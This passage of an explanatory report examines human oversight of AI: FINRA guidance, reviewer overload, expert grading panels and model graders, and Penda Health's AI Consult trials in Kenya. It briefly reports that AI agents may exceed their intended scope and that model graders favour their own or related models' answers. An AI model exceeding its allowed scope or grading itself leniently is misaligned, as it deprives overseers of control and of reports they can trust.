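The generative AI section of FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) suggests that firms test tools for accuracy and reliability, store prompts and outputs, and record which version of a model they used and when. It also mentions human review of outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this section is much more specific than the previous year's report. FINRA presents these practices as suggestions and does not say what share of outputs a person should check.

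If the chatbot quoted the wrong fee, the firm could use the version record and stored outputs to find out when the error began, which customers received it and whether an update caused it. Without stored outputs, the firm might have to rely on complaints.

When FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026, a quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that FINRA warned about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. They may go beyond their intended scope, and one hallucinated fact can lead to further errors in later steps. FINRA's suggested safeguards include keeping detailed logs, giving staff clear authority to shut an agent down, and denying agents access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

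Unlike review, restricting access still works when the reviewer is tired. An agent that cannot reach the payment system cannot send a customer's money to the wrong account. Garfield.Law's ban on proposing case law works the same way. But restricting access doesn't prevent misleading sentences in emails, so firms still need some form of review for those.

### Whether human review is a good control

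In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned the "human in the loop" as a way to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). *AI assistants for human overseers?* (Bowie, 2026) reported in October that industry speakers at a Bloomberg event, however, stressed the importance of the human check, though Bowie asked how long it would last.

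The case for putting accountability first is that the employee who samples the chatbot's replies usually did not choose the model, set its workload or decide to launch it. If the firm treats her approval as its main safeguard, she may take the blame for other people's decisions, as Green warned about government algorithms. An executive who answers for the whole system can test the chatbot, restrict it, hire more reviewers or withdraw it, and has a reason to choose whatever works.

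Holding a firm accountable, however, does not by itself stop a faulty email from reaching customers. A fine may make the firm more careful in future, but it does not help someone who has already bought the fund, unless that customer is compensated. A principal who catches only a third of serious errors still protects some customers, provided she introduces fewer errors than she removes. Her review records also help establish what the firm knew. Some review therefore usually gives more accountability than none, as long as regulators do not treat her signature as proof that the system was safe.

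The two positions are compatible, and a firm needs both a responsible executive and checks that work. The harder problem is that accountability can be as vague as review. In Britain, regulators can hold named senior managers responsible for failures in their area. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that these findings do little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In the United States, few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to Shaw's *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (2026).

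### Bored and overloaded reviewers

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that employees will stop noticing errors when a model is usually right. Researchers have measured this effect, called automation bias, in physicians. There is less evidence from finance, where the concern so far rests mostly on what managers and industry observers say.

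Reviewers may also have too much to read. Tate and Yang describe this problem in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, which draws on a panel discussion with industry representatives at Victoria University of Wellington. Someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite it. The creator used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. Tate and Yang say these shares have reversed, and that some reviewers "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

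Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. In a 40-hour week, one reviewer could check 20 reports, the output of four writers. With AI, suppose a report takes half an hour to write and four hours to review. The total time per report falls from ten hours to four and a half, but one writer can now produce 80 reports a week, which need 320 hours of review, or eight reviewers. If the firm still has only one reviewer, she can spend only half an hour on each report instead of the four hours it needs.

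The firm can therefore benefit safely only if it limits the number of reports or moves people from writing to reviewing. Tate and Yang describe organisations where managers instead expect faster work from fewer people. They also warn that experts who burn out and leave may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI more, and that firms that stop hiring juniors will have no future experts. Their account is commentary based on a panel, so it shows that the problem is plausible but not how common it is.

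Planted errors can help a firm find out whether a bored reviewer is still paying attention, but they add to an overloaded reviewer's work. Reviewing fewer low-risk messages could help with both boredom and overload, which is a good argument for FINRA's proposal. Under Rule 3110, firms should consider whether a principal has the capacity and time to supervise several offices, but the rule doesn't limit how many messages one person may review. Regulators could ask firms to report the time per review along with the reviewer's name.

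### Where British advisers draw the line

In April 2026, GBST, which sells software to wealth managers, and the consultancy the lang cat asked 178 British financial advisers how they would feel about AI agents doing various tasks for them (GBST, 2026, *62% of UK advisers comfortable with AI in platforms*).

| Task | Comfortable | Neutral | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collating data for annual reviews and reports on whether investments suit a client | 80% | – | – |
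| Identity and anti-money-laundering checks | 76% | – | – |
| Switching and rebalancing investments | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| Pension transfers | 43% | 29% | 29% |

GBST's chief executive, Rob DeDominicis, said that advisers had drawn a "sensible boundary" around AI, with human oversight wherever client money is directly at stake. The figures show a gradual decline in comfort across tasks more than a boundary, since more advisers were comfortable than uncomfortable even with pension transfers, though several asked in written comments to check outputs before the system acts on them. FINRA's suggestion that agents have no access to trading or account changes would rule out automatic rebalancing, which makes it stricter than many of these advisers want.

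Pension transfers warrant more caution than annual reviews. An adviser can correct the data pack for a review before meeting the client, whereas a completed transfer may be hard to reverse and lose the client valuable guarantees. But an error in the review data can also affect the client's money later. If the AI leaves out an old pension, the adviser may recommend the wrong investments without noticing the omission. The adviser should at least compare the list of accounts with the previous year's.

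It is also unclear how advisers in the survey understood "pension transfers". The term could mean deciding whether a client should move her pension or only processing the paperwork after she has decided, and these carry very different risks. Nearly a third of the advisers could not describe what agentic AI does. GBST also has a commercial interest in the answers, since the first use of its own AI agents is to process requests to transfer pensions out.

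One adviser explained the preference for people by saying a human "will be more likely to spot if something is awry". That may be true of an adviser who knows the client and has time to check, but the survey measured how comfortable advisers felt, not how many bad transfers they would catch.

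## Panels of experts who grade AI answers

A firm that tests an AI system by having experts grade its answers usually needs several experts, because they disagree about what counts as a good answer. The firm's choice of experts, grading criteria and method for settling disagreements can all change the system's score.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark AI answers to 3,800 questions from flashcards for a German medical exam. Each question was a sentence with a gap, in the style of "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is …". Five language models filled every gap, producing 19,000 answers. For each answer, a physician could choose "correct", "incorrect" or, if they lacked the expertise to judge, "abstain".

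### Choosing the experts

All ten physicians were co-authors of the study. Judging by the author list, eight appear to work in neurology departments, but the exam covers far more than neurology. A neurologist who grades an answer about childbirth has to rely on what she remembers from her general training. Physicians could abstain, which helps only if they realise that they don't know. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

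For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had 141 physicians write and check 2,500 test cases across 36 specialties. In the largest of three groups, 100 hospital physicians wrote about 1,800 cases, colleagues in the same specialty checked them, and 19 more senior physicians inspected a sample.

### Writing and piloting the rubric

Under the German rubric, an answer is correct if it is medically accurate and sufficiently complete, whatever its wording. The instructions include examples of borderline cases. For a question about which vitamin matters for blood clotting, "vitamin K" and its chemical name are both correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague. The physicians also had the flashcard's own answer as guidance. This probably made them agree with each other more often, and a wrong flashcard could have misled them all.

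Graders need a list of criteria to judge a longer answer. In a pilot for ClinConsensus, short lists missed important content and long ones gave too much weight to minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so ClinConsensus uses 30 for every case. A physician marks each criterion as met or not met.

Writing a case with its criteria took 8 to 16 hours, and checking it took another 2 to 4. Zheng and colleagues put the total cost at roughly 1.6 million yuan. That works out to less than 50 yuan (about $7) an hour, so a hospital in Europe or the United States would probably pay far more for the same work.

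A good answer can score low against such a list. Answers that physicians wrote for 285 of the cases met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average when other physicians marked them. Physicians rarely write down every precaution, so long, thorough answers tend to score higher on this kind of rubric than the ones physicians would normally give.

Grading answers against a list of criteria is useful because it exposes omissions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, built such lists from the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. Three specialists agreed on templates for each stage of care, a model helped fill in each patient's details, and the specialists reviewed the resulting 17,688 criteria. An answer earns 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5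 for each it partly meets and 0 for each omission, and loses 0.5 for each error.

The type of mistake the models made varied by stage. They omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got only 0.3% wrong when planning the initial tests, but omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong when determining how far the cancer had spread.

Lists of criteria are less effective at exposing fabrications, because nobody can predict every false statement a model might make. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes hallucinations as a blind spot of medical evaluation and tests this by inserting them into answers, then grading the original and altered versions. A rubric can partly address the problem with a general criterion, such as the one Zhang and colleagues use against claims that the patient's record does not support.

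### Blinding, number of markers and adjudication

Blinding means hiding who or what produced an answer, so that graders cannot favour or penalise it for that reason. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, gave physicians and models the same report format, mixed their reports at random and had five senior specialists score them. The common format matters because removing names is often not enough to hide the source. In an OpenAI study of professional work, some outputs were recognisable by their dashes or use of the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

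In the German study, all ten physicians marked the same 200 questions, and two physicians marked each of the other 3,600. This took about 10,600 reviews, compared with 38,000 if all ten had marked every question.

After the first round, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers marked by two physicians had no majority verdict. The tenth physician then marked them, which settled 2,537 (92%). The tenth physician could decide a disputed answer either way, whereas the second reviewer in Utah's prescription pilot could only raise the AI's score. A few answers stayed undecided or became tied because physicians had abstained. The researchers excluded all answers without a verdict, 2% of the total.

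Adjudication does not correct mistakes that both of the original physicians make, because two matching verdicts stand even if the tenth physician disagrees. The 200 shared questions allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. On average, a physician differed from the majority of the other nine on 11.7% of answers. If two physicians never did so on the same answer, they would disagree with each other on twice that, 23.4%. They actually disagreed on 15.9%, which implies that both differed from the majority, and therefore agreed with each other, on roughly 4% of answers.

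### What Cohen's kappa adds to a percentage

Two physicians who marked answers at random would still agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure of inter-rater agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the physicians always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two physicians mark 100 answers and agree on 90. The table shows what happens if each physician calls half of the answers correct, and if each calls only a tenth correct.

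| | Half correct | A tenth correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 45 | 5 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 |

When few answers are correct, the physicians can reach 90% agreement mostly by rejecting obvious failures. In the right-hand column, at least one physician accepted 15 answers, but both accepted only five of them. Despite the high overall agreement, this should worry a hospital that wants to know which answers it can use.

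In the German study, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, and the average kappa was 0.61. These figures imply that pairs would have agreed on about 59% of answers by chance. The physicians therefore achieved around three fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance, which researchers usually call moderate to substantial.

The results for individual models show why percent agreement and kappa are both useful. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 compared with 0.66) because only 13.6% of its answers were correct.

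The physicians agreed much less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard than about correctness. Philipp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two raters and runs from 0 at chance level to 1. Alpha was 0.21 for difficulty and 0.60 for correctness. The instructions defined correctness with examples but left difficulty to each physician's impression, which may explain part of the gap. How hard a question seems also depends on the physician's specialty.

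The physicians' average ratings of question difficulty were informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five models, correctly answered 75.9% of the questions rated easiest and 47.3% of those rated hardest. A hospital could therefore use several physicians' ratings to find difficult questions, but should not rely on one physician's rating.

A high kappa does not prove that the experts are right, since they may share a gap in their knowledge. Agreement on flashcards also does not establish that a system is safe with patients. To establish safety, physicians have to examine real cases, as auditors of an AI tool did in Kenya.

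### Two groups of Chinese physicians

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a different panel would reach the same verdicts. Two separately organised panels, of 90 and 45 physicians, graded the same answers from 11 models to 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this produced 82,500 matched decisions. The larger panel were mostly residents, who are still in specialist training, while the smaller panel had no residents.

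Their measure of agreement, Macro-F1, starts with the criteria that the groups marked as met:

2B / (2B + D)

Here B is the number of criteria that both groups marked as met, and D is the number on which they disagreed. The researchers calculated the same score for unmet criteria and averaged the two. This average ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models, with a mean of 0.772. Both groups marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met, so the mean corresponds very roughly to 77% agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

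The physicians disagreed most about answers that were sensible but vague. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, had nearly fainted and had a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview, but the groups' agreement on it was only 0.253, compared with 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. The disputed criteria for Claude's answer required explicit instructions, such as when to seek emergency care, and the physicians differed on whether general advice was enough.

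A rubric that states whether implied advice counts could prevent many of these disputes. Implied advice probably shouldn't count in this case, because a patient who has nearly fainted needs to know exactly when to call an ambulance.

### Panels of lawyers and finance professionals

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) did similar work for law and finance in *PRBench*. Their employer, Scale AI, sells data and tests to AI developers. They recruited 182 professionals, including lawyers with a law degree and finance specialists with a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. These experts wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work, such as working out how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock.

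The main difference from the German panel is that these experts mostly wrote the rubrics and left the marking to a model. They gave each criterion a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for faults. The score for an answer is

(sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the answer) / (sum of all positive weights)

A rubric might have three desirable criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4, and one serious fault with a weight of −8. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 16/20, or 0.8. If it also contains the fault, it scores 8/20, or 0.4. ClinConsensus instead weights every criterion equally, so missing a dangerous drug interaction lowers the score only as much as missing a minor detail.

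For each task, a second expert reviewed and edited the first expert's work. Independent experts then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as sound. This is encouraging, but accepting a finished criterion is easier than writing the same one independently. When two experts marked the same answers on 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589, close to the German physicians' figure.

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), expert graders compared finished work from models and professionals and ranked it, using no rubric for the main results. They were not told which was which, though Grok's work revealed its source. Each comparison took over an hour. The study's experts came from 44 occupations, including law and finance, and had 14 years' experience on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the applicants who wanted to write tasks.

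This method captures qualities that are hard to list, such as whether a client could use a report as it stands. But it shows only which piece of work is better, so a firm could not use it to decide whether the better one is safe to send. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, when chance alone would give at least 50%.

### Model graders

Few firms can afford to reconvene a panel for every new version of a system, so many use a model grader, an AI model that is given the question, the answer and the rubric and grades the answer. Developers check the grader by having it grade answers that experts have already graded. They then compare how closely it agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with one another.

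| Study | Measure | Experts with one another | Best or chosen grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Kappa with the majority | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.772 | 0.826 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exact agreement | 84.0% | 80.1% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement on rankings | 70.8% | 65.7% |

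The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In the German study, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the panel's majority almost as well as an individual physician did. The two smallest of the nine graders did much worse, with kappas of 0.444 and 0.327. All nine ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better.

For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts to grade AI answers. The grader agreed with each group of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other. It was tested on answers from models it had not seen in training, but apparently on the same 250 cases, so it may do worse on new cases.

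In the oncology study, three physicians marked 108 answers without knowing which model had written them or what verdict the grader had given. The grader agreed with them on only 69.0% of the criteria about the patient's current state and whether the evidence was sufficient, a more important weakness that the 80.1% figure doesn't show. But the physicians agreed with one another on just 69.3% of these criteria, so the grader agreed with them almost as often as they agreed among themselves.

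The grader fell short mainly on criteria about safety, where it agreed with the physicians 91.2% of the time, and about unsupported claims, where it agreed 84.8% of the time. The published averages imply that the physicians agreed with one another on about 97% of these two kinds of criteria, if the reviewed cases had the usual mix. Wrong verdicts on these criteria could also be the most harmful.

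#### Bias towards similar models

Model graders may also favour their own answers or those of related models. Philipp and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts with those of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five models that graded their own answers accepted them more often than the outside graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while the fifth accepted its own less often. In five of six comparisons, graders also judged a related model's answers more favourably than the outside graders did.

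This comparison does not fully separate favouritism from leniency, because a grader that accepts too many answers from every model would show the same gap. Either way, the effect is large enough to change a ranking, since the two most accurate models in the study were only 9.4 points apart. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GDPval grader, which was based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts when it graded work by capable OpenAI models.

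Graders also differ in how strict they are. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. These differences matter less for ranking models than for deciding whether a system passes. A hospital that requires 50% and uses GPT-5.1 as the grader could reject systems that its own physicians would approve.

#### When a case should go back to people

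AI graders rarely abstain. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the German physicians, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers, and seven of the nine graders abstained on about 0.5% or less. A firm therefore needs to choose the cases for human review itself, although the simplest rule would be to have the grader abstain on uncertain cases.

A person could review the cases on which AI graders from different companies disagree, but this can be a lot of work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that pairs of graders gave the same verdict only 72.3% to 77.2% of the time in a check on GDPval tasks, so about a quarter of the cases would go to a person. Graders that agree can also be wrong. The best combination of five graders in the German study was practically no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone, perhaps because the models make some of the same mistakes.

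Given the oncology results, experts should also check the grader's verdicts on safety criteria, including the favourable ones, at least for answers where an error could do serious harm. Systems that score close to a pass mark need human marking too, because a slightly stricter grader could reverse the result. Checking a random sample of the remaining verdicts would show whether the grader's verdicts still match the experts' after either model is updated.

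### When experts disagree for good reasons

Even careful experts with a clear rubric sometimes disagree. *HealthBench*, OpenAI's large test of health conversations, includes thousands of verdicts by different physicians on the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict physicians generally were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, while 81.8% was specific to the case and not explained by the other factors in the analysis.

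Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would therefore change little. But the unexplained variation includes both real differences of opinion and inconsistency, since a physician may mark the same answer differently on another day. A panel could estimate the inconsistency by having each physician mark some answers again a few weeks later.

Written reasons help to show why experts disagree, and some disagreements can then be resolved without a vote. If two lawyers disagree because one assumed New York law and the other English law, somebody can add the missing jurisdiction to the question. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to indicate the jurisdiction for this reason. If a physician overlooked a line in the answer, she can correct her verdict.

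Other disputes arise because more than one answer is reasonable. When a scan shows a slightly enlarged lymph node, one oncologist may treat it as a sign that the cancer has spread, while another wants a biopsy first. If both positions are defensible, the rubric should allow either, as long as the AI's answer mentions the uncertainty. A majority vote would mark one reasonable answer as wrong, and a different panel might have rejected the other one instead.

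Discussion before marking can make verdicts more consistent, but less experienced members may adopt the most senior member's view. The German physicians did not confer, so their kappa measures how closely their independent opinions matched. A panel can keep this information and still benefit from discussion if members mark alone first, then discuss only the disputed answers.

A panel should also report how many answers stayed in dispute. If experts agree that 700 of 1,000 answers are acceptable and 200 are not, the system's accuracy is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of the other 100 are acceptable. Reporting only 75% would hide that range. If one member believes that an answer could seriously harm a patient, the others should examine her reason before they outvote her, because she may be the only one who knows about the danger.

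## Clinics in Kenya that improved an AI tool with clinician feedback and audits

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had physicians grade an AI tool's advice on real visits and redesigned the tool based on how its clinicians used it. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a supervised year of practice. The tool, AI Consult, reads a clinical officer's notes and comments on them, and the officer decides whether its criticism is right.

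### The first version and its audit

From February 2024, Penda's clinicians could press a button during a visit to send their notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Early users complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a one-paragraph version, which became the most popular. Some clinicians asked for advice only when a case seemed difficult. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because clinicians who are wrong but confident see no reason to ask.

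Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, comparing the notes before the AI's advice, the advice and the final notes. The team scored the advice in each case from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge one because the notes had too little detail. The team found no harmful advice, but in many cases clinicians had ignored correct advice.

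*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of the same version, was less reassuring. The researchers came from a Kenyan medical research programme, the global health nonprofit PATH and Penda itself. Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the answers, including major safety concerns in 2.5%. Penda's follow-up found that no patient was harmed.

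If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be 0.922^99, or about 0.03%, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. For major concerns alone, the chance would be about 8%, so the audit could have missed those by bad luck. The two groups of reviewers probably had different ideas of minor harm, and Penda's team was judging its own product. The later study also covered only the longest type of answer, and its figure may be too high. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and in many of them the AI had only failed to flag a mistake already in the notes.

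### What the second version changed

Since January 2025, AI Consult has read the notes automatically whenever the clinician leaves one of the main fields, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means it has flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change their decision.

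Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert pointed to his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she'd had to press a button to consult the tool, she probably would not have done so for what seemed to be a cold.

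Penda made many smaller changes before the launch and in the first month of use.

| What Penda found | How it found out | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident clinicians did not ask for advice | Usage figures and interviews | The AI reads the notes of every visit |
| Advice came after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | Testing | The AI responds as she completes each field |
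| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | Testing | A green tick appears when there is no concern |
| Gaps in the patient's history caused too many red alerts | Testing | A more lenient threshold for history |
| The AI asked for tests the clinics did not offer | Surveys and online discussions | New instructions for the model |
| Advice arrived too late | Watching clinicians at work | Faster software, with answers in under three seconds on average |

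The last problem did not appear before launch because it arose only when many clinicians used the tool at once.

### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Korom and colleagues studied the rollout of the second version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse and report it. Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County.

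OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

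Those error rates are high, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, far below the 0.61 of the German panel that marked flashcard answers. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, so the improvement in the records is probably real. But the raters saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Some may have recorded their reasoning better without treating patients differently. Grading by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may be larger because the clinicians were already adjusting their notes to suit a language model.

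The benefit to patients was unclear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it.

### Coaching and ignored warnings

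To see whether clinicians acted on the warnings, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last rating of at least one part of the notes was red. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the same rate for both groups.

At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were having little effect. Penda then chose a respected clinician in each clinic to coach colleagues, discussed real cases in training sessions and told clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. It also persuaded some clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because warnings are of little use once the patient has collected the medicine. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

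Treatment errors fell by 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and by 12.7% in the main period. The difference suggests that coaching helped, but Penda had also made the software faster and revised the prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from coaching. Even with coaching, the clinicians who ignored the most warnings improved at first and then slipped back.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the AI issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Early in the rollout, red alerts did not always appear on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these. In the group where the tool ran silently and clinicians could not see its advice, a young adult with chest pain died after it had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. A drawback of silent testing is that it withholds good advice as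 well as bad.

### Whether the later trial confirms the result

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues that was designed to measure patients' outcomes. It ran from April to July 2025 and included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who were randomly assigned to work with or without the second version of the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH sponsored it. Most of the authors worked for research institutes and universities in Kenya and Britain. Two of the authors from Penda hold stock options in the company. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

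The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned hospital care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. Even the adjusted difference could be due to chance, since the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

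The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial may also understate the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended and reassigned clinicians to groups, so many in the group without the tool had probably used it before and may have learned from it.

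The trial confirmed that the records improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher with the tool. However, the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been partly rating the AI's own wording. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably improve. Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians write down and plan to do, but neither shows that patients recover more often.

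### What ratings, edits and ignored warnings measure

Clinicians rated 31% of the first version's answers and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. Yet physicians found potential harm in 7.8% of the answers they reviewed from that version. With the second version, clinicians rated 12.5% of 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of the ratings were positive. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful only about half the time. A thumbs-up on a green tick may only mean that the clinician was pleased to be right, and the few clinicians who rate answers may differ from the rest.

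Ratings are more useful for spotting changes. About 13% were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the prompts, and 4% to 7% in later weeks. A sudden rise after an update would be a reason to read the answers that users disliked.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of the quality of care. When physicians judged that the clinic had given patients an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all their medicines were appropriate. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that tried to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore prescribe more unnecessary drugs.

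Clinicians' edits are also hard to interpret. After advice from the first version, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the reviewed visits. Sometimes the notes needed no change, but in about two fifths of those visits the clinician had ignored helpful advice. Clinicians also followed 58% of the harmful recommendations and only 22% of the beneficial ones. This gap may partly reflect how the study counted, because a clinician could "follow" advice that endorsed a mistake already in the notes by doing nothing, but had to change something to follow good advice.

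A correction to an AI draft can itself be wrong, as it was in nearly half of the disagreements over hospital quality measures mentioned earlier. A hospital that treated every human answer as correct would have counted almost twice as many AI errors in those disagreements as there were. Training the model on those answers would then have taught it the staff's mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues also recommend recording how long people spend on review as well as what they edit. This can help identify drafts that were probably not read, such as those approved unchanged after two seconds.

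An ignored warning can mean that the clinician did not see it, did not read it or had good reason to reject it. Some complained of false alarms, such as a red alert for prescribing an injection even though the notes said the patient vomited everything. The physicians' ratings show which warnings deserve attention:

| AI's final verdict | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
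|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red verdict on treatment was a useful warning sign, although nearly a third of those visits had no treatment error. A third of treatments with a green verdict contained an error. For tests, the colour was almost no help in identifying errors.

In the later trial, the family physicians judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified, so false alarms cannot explain most of the failure to follow advice.

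Penda was right to worry about ignored warnings, but the share of visits left in red should not fall to zero. By the end of the rollout, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. If about 4% of alerts give bad advice, some of these clinicians may have been following wrong alerts, or rewording their notes until the red disappeared. Ranking clinicians by this rate could encourage both. It would be better to have physicians review at least a sample of the ignored alerts and count only those they judge correct.

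### From feedback to better answers

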